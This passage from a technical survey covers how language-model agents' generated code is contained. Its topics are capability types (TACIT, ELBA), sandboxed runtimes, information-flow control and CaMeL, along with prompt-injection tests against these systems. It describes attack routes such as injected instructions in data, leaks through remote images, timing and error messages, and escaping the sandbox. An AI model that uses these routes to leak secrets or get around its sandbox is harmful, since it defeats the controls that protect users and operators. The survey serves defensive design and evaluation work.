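*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses types to restrict agents, which are language models that act by writing and running programs. In its main example, an agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that fetches an entry returns a `Trusted Bib`, a type the agent's code cannot construct, and the function that adds an entry to the file accepts only that type.

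The agent could still bypass both functions by writing text to the file directly. Haskell can prevent this because a function's type shows whether it reads files, writes them or uses the network. The system, called ELBA, requires the agent's program to have a type that allows only calculations without side effects and calls to three bibliography functions. If the code contains a direct file write, ELBA rejects the program before it runs and returns the type error to the model, which tries again.

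Kern's approach assumes that programmers mean well, but an agent may be following an attacker's instructions. Zhou and colleagues can therefore restrict agents to Safe Haskell, a version of Haskell without the features that let code bypass its types. The types still guarantee only the source of each entry, so an agent can add a genuine DBLP entry for the wrong paper.

### Who writes the rule?

The compiler enforces the rule in `check_read` even if that rule is wrong. If the developer compares the user's company with the invoice's, instead of the user with the owner, the program still compiles and every colleague can read the invoice. STORM would likewise prove that a program obeys a mistaken `IsOwner`.

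Larger applications often write their rules in a policy language such as Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA, and a policy engine uses them to allow or deny each request. A proof value can guarantee that a handler consulted the engine, but the engine's decision depends on the policy. Several projects in 2026 had language models write these policies.

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) translated written requirements into Rego. They counted a policy as correct only if it compiled, passed a style check, allowed the requests it should and denied the others. Breaking the task into structured steps raised the share of correct policies from 15.3% to 50.3%. Ownership conditions improved more, from 40% correct to 100%, so most of the remaining failures came from other parts of the policy.

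Another approach limits what the model writes. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the model fills in a small fixed template, and a conventional compiler turns the completed template into a policy. Every output then compiles, but the model can still fill in the template incorrectly.

Written requirements are also often incomplete. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bookstore whose documentation lets publishers view their own books but doesn't define "own". The definition is in the program, which records the publisher's username as the book's owner. A comment elsewhere adds that one publisher, Dante, may also see a particular book that belongs to William.

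Reparo gives a model an application's code, comments and documentation and asks it to write the policy. On 228 GitHub projects, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid after automatic repairs. A different model then used the same material to work out which requests the application should allow. The policies matched its answers in 76% to 80% of cases for Rego and 98% to over 99% for OpenFGA. Even high agreement is weak evidence of correctness, because both models could misread the same comment. Developers' own policies are also a poor standard, since 41% to 56% of those in the projects failed the official validation tools.

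In *AutoCedar*, a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves the meaning of each requirement before a model writes the policy. The system combines the approved statements into a precise description of what the policy must allow and deny. A solver then compares the finished policy with this description for every possible request. Vatsa and colleagues had independently written reference policies for 200 cases. AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the reference in 178 of them, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

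The solver cannot correct a mistake in the description. In one example, a musician wants to let her band download her new album. A model might give each user a role and allow downloads if the role is "band member", but then members of any band could download it. The correct rule checks whether the user belongs to the band that made this album. Both versions are valid Cedar, and Vatsa and colleagues note that no later check can reveal the wrong one. The reviewer therefore has to notice it when approving the data model.

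## What does a capability-restricted runtime prevent?

A capability-restricted runtime prevents a program from using any file, network connection or other resource it hasn't been given. Because the runtime limits what code can reach while it runs, it can contain even a program that nobody has read. The earlier mechanisms instead constrain how people and models write code, and most of them assume an honest author.

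### Ambient authority

On Linux or Windows, a program normally runs with all the permissions of the user who started it. When it asks for a file by name, the operating system checks only whether the user may open that file. A script that draws a chart from one spreadsheet can therefore also read the user's private keys, delete their photos and connect to any server. This is called ambient authority, which means that all code in a process, including every library, can use these permissions without being explicitly given them.

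Ambient authority makes hostile code dangerous, and it can also let an attacker misuse code that isn't hostile. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example, from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler and its file of usage statistics, STAT, were in a directory called SYSX. To let the compiler update STAT, the company gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one chose BILL, the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write to BILL, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

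Hardy considers several repairs, none of which works well:

- The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
- It could refuse any file in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to that directory.
- It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

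The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct, but it became wrong without being changed when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and its user's, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources. The last time Hardy wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

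His solution is the capability, an unforgeable value that both names a resource and gives the right to use it. The compiler writes statistics through its own capability for STAT and debugging output through a capability the user supplies, and it never handles a file name. A user who may not write to BILL has no capability for that file to give the compiler. The `CanRead` value in the invoice example works in much the same way, since it identifies an invoice and permits the program to load it.

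Unix file descriptors, the numbers that stand for a process's open files, are similar. In the solution from UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher opens the debugging file and passes its descriptor to the compiler. The compiler can't obtain another file by guessing a number. But on an ordinary Unix system it could still open files by name, so the host must also remove that ability.

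Capabilities don't protect a program that picks the wrong one. If the compiler kept its capabilities in a table and let users select an entry by typing its name, a user could select STAT and overwrite it. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks for programs in a language-based model. It also proved that object capabilities differ fundamentally from access control, in which the system checks a request against a list of permissions.

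### The rules of object capabilities

In an object-capability language, every reference to an object is a capability. Code can use an object only if one of these is true:

1. The code started with the reference, because the host supplied it as a global variable or a module.
2. The code created the object itself.
3. The code received the reference as an argument or a return value, from something with which it already had contact.

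References must also be impossible to forge, which requires memory safety. If a program could turn any number into a pointer, it could guess the address of an object that nobody gave it.

These rules let a reviewer work out what a program can ever reach. Suppose a script starts without a network connection, and no object it can reach will supply one. The script can't guess a reference to a connection and has no function that opens one, so it can never get one. The reviewer therefore needs to examine only the objects the script starts with and whatever their methods can return.

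A host can also wrap a powerful object in a weaker one. For example, it might keep an object that can write to a file and give a script a wrapper whose only method reads the file. If the wrapper has a switch that only the host controls, the host can withdraw access later.

### WebAssembly and WASI

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that compilers for C, Rust, Go and other languages can produce. A WebAssembly module can calculate, but it has no instruction for opening a file or contacting a server. The *Security* document for Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, explains that a module can interact with the outside only through imports, which are functions the host provides to the module, and exports, which are functions the module provides to the host.

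The runtime also keeps the module out of the host's memory. Pointers in the original program become positions within a separate block of memory, and the runtime stops any access outside that block. A C program with a buffer overflow can still corrupt its own data, so WebAssembly doesn't make C memory-safe. But the overflow can't reach the host's data unless the runtime has a flaw.

WASI is a standard set of imports for files, networks, clocks and similar resources. According to WASI's *Security*, the way a host grants them depends on the version:

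- In the first version, the host opens certain files or directories before the module starts and passes it their descriptors. The module can open files beneath a directory it received, but it can't ask for another directory.
- In the second, each kind of access is a separate import. A reviewer can list a program's imports without running it and see, for example, that it has no way to use the network.
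- In the third, the host grants network access to the program as a whole. In the second version, the program's code had to pass a network handle to each call.

The Bytecode Alliance's announcement *WASI 0.3* describes the same arrangement for web requests, which a program can send only if it has an import named `client`.

File grants are coarser because Wasmtime sets permissions for each directory. Its read-only setting lets a program read everything it can reach beneath that directory. To share only one file, a host has to put it alone in a directory or open it and pass the program a handle.

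### Hardened JavaScript

JavaScript is memory-safe, so programs can't forge references. But it breaks the object-capability rules in two ways. All code can call powerful functions such as `fetch`, which sends web requests. Any code can also change the built-in objects that the rest of the program uses. If a library replaces the standard method for sorting arrays, it can read every array that the rest of the program sorts.

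Hardened JavaScript removes both problems. Endo's *SES*, the documentation for a library that implements it, describes three additions to the language. `lockdown` freezes the shared built-in objects. `Compartment` creates an environment with its own global variables and no `fetch`. `harden` freezes an object and everything reachable through its properties, so that a program can pass it to others safely. A host might use them like this:

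```js
lockdown();

let count = 0;
const counter = harden({ inc() { count++; } });

const guest = new Compartment({
  globals: { counter },
  __options__: true
});
guest.evaluate(generatedCode);
```

The generated code can increase the count but can't read it, reset it or replace the `inc` method. It also starts with no access to files, the network, a clock or random numbers. Random numbers are excluded because two programs that draw from the same generator could use it to exchange messages.

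The host can grant a guest as little as a single method, but it has to design every object it passes in. If it passes a `Map`, JavaScript's built-in table of keys and values, guests can still change the contents after `harden` has frozen the object. The host also has to call `lockdown` before any untrusted code runs.

MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, uses Hardened JavaScript to contain plugins and third-party libraries. According to Endo, a tool called LavaMoat examines which powers each library appears to need, writes a policy that people can review, and enforces it when the program runs. A date-formatting library, for example, presumably needs no network access. If an attacker took over that library and added code to steal passwords, the policy would deny the new code access to the network.

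### Deno

Deno, a runtime for JavaScript and TypeScript, also denies access to files, the network, environment variables and other programs by default. The user grants access on the command line:

```sh
deno run --allow-read=sales.csv --allow-write=report.html report.ts
```

Deno's *Permissions* describes flags that grant access to a single file, server, environment variable or program. But as Deno's *Security and permissions* explains, all code on the same thread shares these permissions, so a date-formatting library used in `report.ts` could also overwrite the report. A developer can move untrusted code to a separate worker with fewer permissions.

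Deno's flags reduce ambient authority but don't replace it with capabilities. Code still opens files by name, and Deno checks each name against a list. If Tymshare's compiler ran in Deno with write access to the SYSX directory, the same user could destroy the billing file, BILL, by naming it as the debugging file. Limiting write access to the statistics file, STAT, would protect BILL, but a user could destroy the statistics the same way.

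Deno's documentation advises users to treat either the `--allow-run` or the `--allow-ffi` flag as full access. `--allow-run` lets a program start other programs, which Deno's restrictions don't cover. `--allow-ffi` lets it load compiled machine code that bypasses the checks.

Even if the user has not granted network access, Deno can download the modules that a program imports, unless the user restricts Deno to modules already on the machine. For completely untrusted code, Deno's developers recommend also using operating system protections and a virtual machine.

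### Isolates with bindings

An isolate is a separate instance of a JavaScript engine, with its own memory. Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on servers around the world, uses isolates based on V8, the engine in Chrome. *Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, 2025) describes how the company adapted these isolates for code that language models write.

AI agents often reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to describe tools that a model can call. Normally the model calls one tool, reads the result, then calls the next. Cloudflare's Code Mode instead presents the tools as TypeScript functions, and the model writes one program that calls them. Code Mode runs each program in a new isolate, then discards the isolate. An isolate needs only a few megabytes of memory and starts in a few milliseconds, so this adds little delay.

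The program has no internet access. It can use only its bindings, objects that the host places in its environment. Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, give an example with a chat room, shortened here:

```js
let worker = env.LOADER.load({
  mainModule: "agent.js",
  modules: { "agent.js": agentCode },
  env: { CHAT_ROOM: chatRoom },   // the only binding
  globalOutbound: null            // no internet access
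});
```

The chat room object has methods for reading old messages, subscribing to new ones and posting. To let an agent summarise the discussion but not post, a host can supply an object without the posting method.

Varda and colleagues prefer bindings to the common alternative, in which the program sends ordinary web requests and a filter blocks those that aren't allowed. The filter has to correctly interpret every detail that could change a request's meaning, including its headers and parameters. With a binding, the host provides only the allowed functions, so there is nothing else to filter.

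Bindings also keep passwords and access keys away from the generated code. When the program calls a binding, the host adds the key and forwards the request. Varda and Pai conclude that the model cannot write code that leaks a key. This holds for keys that stay with the host, but a tool might return a document that contains a password. Even when the key is hidden, the program can still make any request that the binding accepts.

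Cloudflare has since extended the method to gateways that connect agents to many MCP servers. Its *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) describes the method as the default there, although Cloudflare still calls its Code Mode developer library experimental.

| Design | What code lacks at the start | How small a grant can be | What the host has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly with WASI | All outside access | One imported function or open file | The choice of imports and directories |
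| Hardened JavaScript | Files, network, clock, random numbers | One method of one object | Calling `lockdown` first, and the design of each object it passes in |
| Deno | Files, network, environment variables, other programs | One file, server, variable or program, shared by all code on a thread | The flags, especially `--allow-run` and `--allow-ffi` |
| Isolates in Code Mode | Internet access and everything else outside the isolate | One method of one binding | The bindings, and blocking the internet |

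### A report script with two handles

Suppose a manager asks a model for a program that turns a file of sales records into a report. The records include comments from customers, and the model reads some of them while writing the program. An attacker could have left instructions for the model in a comment, so the host treats the program as untrusted. It compiles the program to WebAssembly and runs it like this:

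```sh
wasmtime run report.wasm < sales.csv > report.html
```

The shell opens `sales.csv` for reading and `report.html` for writing, then passes both handles to the program, much as the launcher does for Hardy's compiler. The program receives no directory handle, so it cannot open any other file. It also receives a third handle for writing error messages to the user's terminal. Some terminals act on special character sequences, so Wasmtime filters these out.

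| What the program tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Read private keys or other files | Fails, because it has no handle for them |
| Send the records to an outside server | Fails, because it has no network access |
| Change `sales.csv` | Fails, because the handle only permits reading |
| Run a shell command | Fails, because no import starts programs |
| Read passwords from environment variables | Fails, because the host passed none |
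| Report false totals | Succeeds |
| Copy customers' addresses into the report | Succeeds |
| Add a script or a remote image to the report | Succeeds, and takes effect when somebody opens the report |
| Run forever or fill the disk | Succeeds unless the host sets limits |

The program has no network access, but it can still leak data through a remote image. If it puts sales figures into the image's address, the manager's browser sends them to the attacker's server when it requests the image. The host can prevent this by letting the program produce only a table of numbers and text, which a trusted auto-escaping template turns into a web page.

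The same restrictions remove some vulnerability classes from non-malicious programs. In path traversal (CWE-22), an attacker supplies a file name such as `../../etc/passwd` and the program opens it. Even if the report program contained this mistake or a shell injection flaw (CWE-78), it could not open the file or run a command. Without network access, it also can't be used for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf.

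Programs that need more powers get less protection. If a photo site gives its program access to a directory containing every customer's pictures, a path traversal flaw can still show one customer another's photos, though the runtime limits the damage to that directory. A program with a database connection can still be vulnerable to SQL injection, so it also needs a safe query type.

### Using up time, memory and disk space

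Code with no access to anything outside its runtime can still run forever. According to Endo's documentation, a program in a compartment can take unlimited time and memory, so the host has to run it in a separate process that the host can stop. Deno lets programs use some kinds of storage without permission, and a program can fill the disk this way.

A host can limit a program's running time in Wasmtime by turning on "fuel", a budget that the program uses up as it executes instructions. If the host has configured fuel so that programs regularly return control, but a program can still loop without ever doing so, Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* gives this as an example of a vulnerability in Wasmtime.

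### Timing channels

A program can sometimes infer data it has no right to read by measuring how long operations take. Modern processors predict which instructions come next and run them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but may leave traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. Spectre attacks use timing to detect those traces and infer what is in memory. Capability rules don't forbid this, because the program never uses a reference to the secret data.

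Cloudflare defends against timing attacks by denying programs a way to measure time. According to Cloudflare's *Security model*, the clock doesn't advance while a program is calculating, and the program has no other timer and no second thread with which to build one. An attacker may still be able to use a clock on another machine, so Cloudflare also shuffles memory periodically and moves suspicious programs into separate processes.

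Removing network access makes an outside clock harder to reach, but a binding may provide one by accident. Messages in the chat room example include their posting time, so a program that can post and read messages can estimate the current time. This clock may be too imprecise for an attack, but a host could easily overlook it.

### Flaws in the runtime

Every restriction depends on the runtime that enforces it. In April 2026, Wasmtime's developers fixed 12 security flaws at once, three times as many as in all of 2025. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) rates two of them critical because they could let a program escape its sandbox. The developers found 11 of the 12 with tools based on language models, after three weeks of searching. Neither critical flaw affected the compiler and processor combination that most production systems have used.

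One of the critical flaws was in a part of the compiler that researchers had formally verified. The developers had later changed the code without updating the formal model, so the proof applied to an earlier version of the program. When they updated the model, the verifier found the same flaw that the language models had found.

Isolates have a similar weakness. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security flaws are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the software that separates virtual machines. Cloudflare installs V8's security fixes within hours and adds a second sandbox around the first. A virtual machine for each program would give stronger separation but need more memory and take longer to start.

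### Grants that are too broad

Even a perfect runtime enforces only the permissions the host chose, and the host may choose badly. Cloudflare's own MCP server offers the company's entire API through two tools. If the account behind it can delete websites, a generated program can too, however well the isolate works. In 2026, AI models reached real organisations' systems from tests that their developers had misconfigured.

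Broad permissions are tempting because a program stops when it lacks a permission it needs, while an unnecessary permission causes no visible problem until somebody abuses it. A permission can also allow more than its name suggests. In Deno, a program with permission to read a folder can follow most links inside it to files elsewhere.

Hosts can look for excess permissions by recording which ones programs use. Deno can log every permission check, so a developer can run a program on typical inputs and remove the permissions that never appear in the log. Logging doesn't help when a program could misuse a permission it needs. If a program must both read confidential records and send email, the runtime has no way to distinguish emails that should contain the records from those that shouldn't. Preventing the records from leaking by email requires control over where data goes inside the program,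 which some compilers attempt by tracking capabilities in the program's types.

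## Can a type system keep generated code from leaking data?

A type system can keep generated code from leaking a secret, even if the code needs both the secret and a network connection. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares confidential contracts using a language model on another company's servers. The agent needs permission both to read the contracts and to contact the servers, so permissions alone can't stop the code it generates from copying a contract into a message to the model.

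### Noninterference

The company needs a rule about information flow, meaning where data may go after a program has read it. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) give the example that an attacker who sees a system's output must not be able to infer its secret input. They note that access control and encryption don't directly enforce such rules.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined this idea precisely and called it noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Take any sequence of commands w, and delete every command that came from the first group, G. Each user u in the second group must see the same output either way:

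see(u, w) = see(u, w without G's commands)

For a program with a secret input, the corresponding condition is that changing the secret never changes the public output. If P(s, x) is the public output for secret s and public input x, then for all s₁, s₂ and x:

P(s₁, x) = P(s₂, x)

This condition rules out indirect leaks as well as direct copies. A program that prints "high" when a salary exceeds 100,000 never prints the salary itself, but its output depends on the salary, so it violates the condition.

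*SPA* (2026) distinguishes between confidentiality, which keeps sensitive data from reaching unauthorised destinations, and integrity, which keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need reliable input. The `Trusted Bib` type of Zhou and colleagues enforces integrity by keeping text of unknown origin out of a bibliography, but the contracts need confidentiality.

According to Geoffrey Smith, the idea of checking programs for leaks before they run goes back to work by Dorothy and Peter Denning in the 1970s. The usual method starts by assigning each variable a security level, such as secret or public. Smith notes that several difficulties had kept developers from using this method much. Odersky and colleagues instead track what each piece of code can do.

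### Capture sets

Their system is called TACIT, short for Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types. An agent connects to it through MCP and sends it programs in Scala 3, which Odersky designed. TACIT compiles each program and runs it only if it passes the type checker. Kern assumes that programmers mean well, whereas TACIT is designed for a model that may be an attacker.

The check relies on an experimental part of the Scala compiler called capture checking, which records in a value's type which capabilities the value can reach. Suppose `f` is a capability for writing to a file:

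```scala
(s: String) => f.write(s)      // type: String ->{f} Unit
(s: String) => s.toUpperCase   // type: String -> String
```

The names in braces are the capture set. The first function uses `f`, so `f` appears in its type. (`Unit` means the function returns no useful value.) The second function has an empty capture set, which makes it pure. It can compute a result from its argument, but it can't write a file, contact a server or change data elsewhere in the program.

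A program can't hide a capability by putting it inside another object. If a logger writes to `f`, its type is `Logger^{f}`, and any function that calls the logger has it in its own capture set. The compiler accepts a function only where the permitted set covers everything the function captures. Since the capture set lists everything the function might use, the compiler also rejects a function that is meant to be pure but contains a file write, even if that write would never run.

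### Computing with a secret without revealing it

TACIT puts the contents of protected files in a wrapper called `Classified`. Its main method is `map`:

```scala
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`map` applies a function to the hidden value and wraps the result. The type `T -> U` allows only pure functions. An agent can count the words in a contract, but the count comes back wrapped, and the agent has no method for unwrapping it.

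One of the programs from the team's tests tried to print an access key for GitHub. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```scala
requestFileSystem("secrets") {
  val hidden = readClassified("/secrets/github.txt")
  hidden.map { k => println("The key is " + k) }
}
```

The compiler rejects it as follows:

1. `readClassified` returns a `Classified[String]`, so `map` requires a pure function that takes a string.
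2. `println` needs a capability for output. Scala supplies this automatically, and the compiler names it `x$1`.
3. The function in the last line therefore has the type `String ->{x$1} Unit`.
4. `map` requires `String -> Unit`, which has an empty capture set. The set {x$1} doesn't fit inside {}, so the compiler reports an error.

TACIT sends the error to the model, and the program never runs. The same rule stops indirect leaks. Code can test the key only inside `map`, and code there can't print anything, not even "yes" or "no". The compiler therefore doesn't have to work out which branches depend on a secret.

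`requestFileSystem` also limits how long a program can use files. It gives the code in its block access to one directory, and the runtime rejects paths outside it. A program might try to keep that access for later:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()   // does not compile
}
```

The inner function captures `fs`, which exists only inside the block, so the compiler rejects code that would let the function escape the block. Access to network connections and external programs works the same way, with a list of permitted servers or commands. Requesting any of this access requires the output capability, so a function inside `map` can't open a connection to send the secret out.

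### Closing Scala's escape hatches

Ordinary Scala has features that would defeat this check. A type cast, for example, could present a function that prints as a pure one. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a restricted form of the language. Scala's *Safe Mode* lists six restrictions:

- The code may not use unchecked casts or pattern matches.
- It may not use the `caps.unsafe` module, which contains ways around capture checking.
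- It may not use `@unchecked` annotations, which silence the compiler's objections.
- It may not use reflection, which lets a running program look up and call code by name.
- Capture checking must be on, and it must also track changes to data.
- The code may use global objects only if their implementations are safe too.

A library author can exempt a reviewed module by marking it `@assumeSafe`, much as a Rust programmer uses an `unsafe` block inside a safe abstraction. Scala's documentation gives the example of a mail function that asks the user to confirm each message. An agent can call this function, but not the unrestricted mailer behind it.

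Safe mode doesn't track exceptions because too many ordinary operations can fail, so a function inside `map` could put a secret in an error message. TACIT handles this at run time by using Scala's `Try` type to turn exceptions into ordinary values that it can wrap. `Try` was hard to fit into capture checking because it passes on only some of the capabilities of the code it runs. Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) explain in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* that types could not express this, so they added categories of capability to the compiler, which a type can include or exclude as a whole.

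### Two output channels and a second model

Everything an agent prints normally becomes part of its conversation with the model. TACIT instead has one output channel that goes back to the model and another that goes only to the user's terminal. Ordinary values look the same on both, but wrapped values don't:

```scala
val summary = requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val contract = readClassified("secret/contract.txt")
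  chat("Summarize:", contract)   // the result is also Classified
}
println(summary)
```

The user sees the summary, while the model receives only `Classified(****)`. The function `chat` sends the contract to a second model that the company trusts, which may run on the company's own computers. An attacker could spoil the summary by putting instructions for this second model in a contract, but the model has no tools and its answer stays wrapped. The harness must also ensure that the second model retains nothing between requests, which the types can't check.

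The wrapper stays in place when the user asks a follow-up question. If the user asks for the summary's length, the agent can compute it with `summary.map(_.length)`, and again only the user sees the number. The drawback is that the agent can't see the protected data, so it can't, for instance, read a contract and then decide which other files to open.

### What the tests found

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent will read. They also made 11 malicious requests. In five they asked for the secrets outright, and in six they posed as someone with authority. Each model attempted all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as ordinary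 strings. The table shows how often the agent's output contained no secrets.

| Model | Trials | Wrapped | Unwrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
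| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

The injections were a weak test because the models resisted nearly all of them without the types. Only three of the 240 unwrapped trials leaked a secret, all with MiniMax. Most of the difference between wrapped and unwrapped trials comes from the malicious requests, and there were only 11 of those. Sonnet leaked secrets in two of them without the wrapper and in none with it, a gap that could easily be chance. MiniMax went from eight leaks to none, which is much harder to explain by chance. The percentages also don't show how often the compiler stopped a leak, since a model may have refused the request before writing any code. The argument from the types is the better reason to expect no leaks, and the trials mainly check that the implementation follows it.

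Wrapping the secrets didn't stop the agents from doing legitimate work. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the tasks with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's low score without the wrapper is partly an artefact of their setup. Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and when it detected an injection, it sometimes stopped to warn the user instead of finishing the task.

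The team also tested whether models work less well when they have to write typed Scala. They compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
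| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The τ²-bench scores rose slightly in all six comparisons, which Odersky and colleagues credit to the clearer return types and the compiler's error messages. None of the τ²-bench functions returns a wrapped value, so these scores show that models can write Scala, but not how well they handle data they can't see. On SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax solved five fewer issues out of 300, probably because coding agents rely heavily on shell commands, which are more awkward to write with TACIT's library.

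Only 0.32% to 7.93% of the τ²-bench programs needed a retry, depending on the model and domain, and those took 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Many of the errors were unrelated to security, such as an unescaped dollar sign in one of Scala's formatted strings. Compiling a typical program takes less than a second. *What's in the Box* (2025) found that capture checking accounted for under 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library.

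### Tracking the data instead of the code

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tackles a similar problem by following data while the program runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its design:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the plan. When the plan needs something from an untrusted document, a second, quarantined model extracts it.
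3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tags and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to an address in meeting notes, and an attacker has changed the address. The privileged model never reads the notes, so the attacker can't change the plan. But the plan would still send the report to the wrong person, so CaMeL also needs the tags. They let the policy block the call because the new address doesn't belong to anyone who may read the report. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with comparable task performance.

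Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on AgentDojo with the same two models that CaMeL's team had used, and took CaMeL's results from the CaMeL paper. Each system let through one attack in 1,926 trials. In TACIT's case, the user asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel among the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counts this as a successful attack because the answer contains the second hotel's name, although TACIT's rules allow an agent to show public reviews.

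The systems differed more in how many tasks they completed:

| AgentDojo domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT and CaMeL comparable, but with o4-mini-high, CaMeL did better in every domain, by more than 28 percentage points on office tasks. In TACIT's version of those tasks, reading emails, files or calendar entries returns wrapped values, which may explain some of the gap.

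TACIT puts fewer limits on code than CaMeL, whose plans can't define their own functions. If they could, checking a plan before it runs would require working out which functions it might pass to which others, and a precise analysis can take exponential time. In TACIT, a function's type lists what it captures, so the compiler can check each part of a program separately. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because dynamic types, exceptions and reflection make programs hard to analyse, and suggests a language that enforces information-flow rules at compile time. *CaMeLoT* has since added a check of CaMeL's plans before they run, using temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events.

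*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues for tracking labels at run time because an agent writes code as it goes, so there is no complete program to analyse beforehand. The paper proves a noninterference theorem for agents written in a small language that does this tracking. TACIT avoids the problem by compiling each piece of code when it arrives. *LACUNA* (2026) applies the same Scala checker to programs with gaps for a model to fill in. If a capability isn't available at a gap, no code the model puts there can use it.

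Odersky and colleagues also argue that run-time systems can no longer track a secret once it enters the model's conversation as plain text. This is a fair objection to tags on individual values, but a system can also label the conversation. *SPA* describes one such system, FIDES, which labels the planner's whole context by combining the labels of everything the planner has read. The drawback is presumably that one confidential document restricts everything the agent does afterwards. *SPA* also points out that detailed tags like CaMeL's can express finer rules than simple labels, but only protect data if the policy for each tool is correct and complete.

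### Wrong answers, timing and trusted code

TACIT doesn't make an agent's answers correct. A summary of a contract may leave out the most important clause, and the program that produced it will still pass the type checker.

A pure function can also leak information through how long it runs. An agent could pass `map` a function that runs a long calculation if the first bit of a key is 1 and returns immediately otherwise, then measure the delay. Repeating this for each bit could in principle reveal a 128-bit key in 128 calls. Odersky and colleagues exclude such channels from their guarantee.

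The type checker does not check external programs. If the list of permitted commands includes Python, a script might open a protected file directly and return the contents as an ordinary string. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only narrow commands such as `git diff` and running TACIT inside a sandbox.

The guarantee also depends on about 1,000 lines of library code and on the functions developers add for each application. If a function sends data but its type doesn't include a capability, the compiler will treat it as pure. TACIT's AgentDojo version may have this problem. The published signature of its `sendEmail` function requires no capability, and the team warns the model in its instructions that side effects inside `map` happen immediately. If the compiler accepts `sendEmail` inside `map`, an agent could email out a wrapped value, and the AgentDojo results would not test the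 full guarantee.

Machine-checked proofs exist for the basic type system behind capture checking, but nobody has yet proved that safe mode provides everything TACIT needs. Scala's documentation still describes capture checking as "highly experimental and unstable".

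## Do models write safer code when the safe way is the default?

Language models seem to write safer code when a library makes the safe option required or the default. But most of the evidence comes from comparing programming languages, not from experiments that changed only the default.

Some of the mechanisms described so far work no matter which model writes the code. If a query function accepts only trusted strings, a program that pastes user input into a query doesn't compile. Most libraries are less strict. They offer a safe function next to an unsafe one, or a safe setting that the caller can leave out, so security depends on what the model usually writes.

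### Measuring working code and secure code

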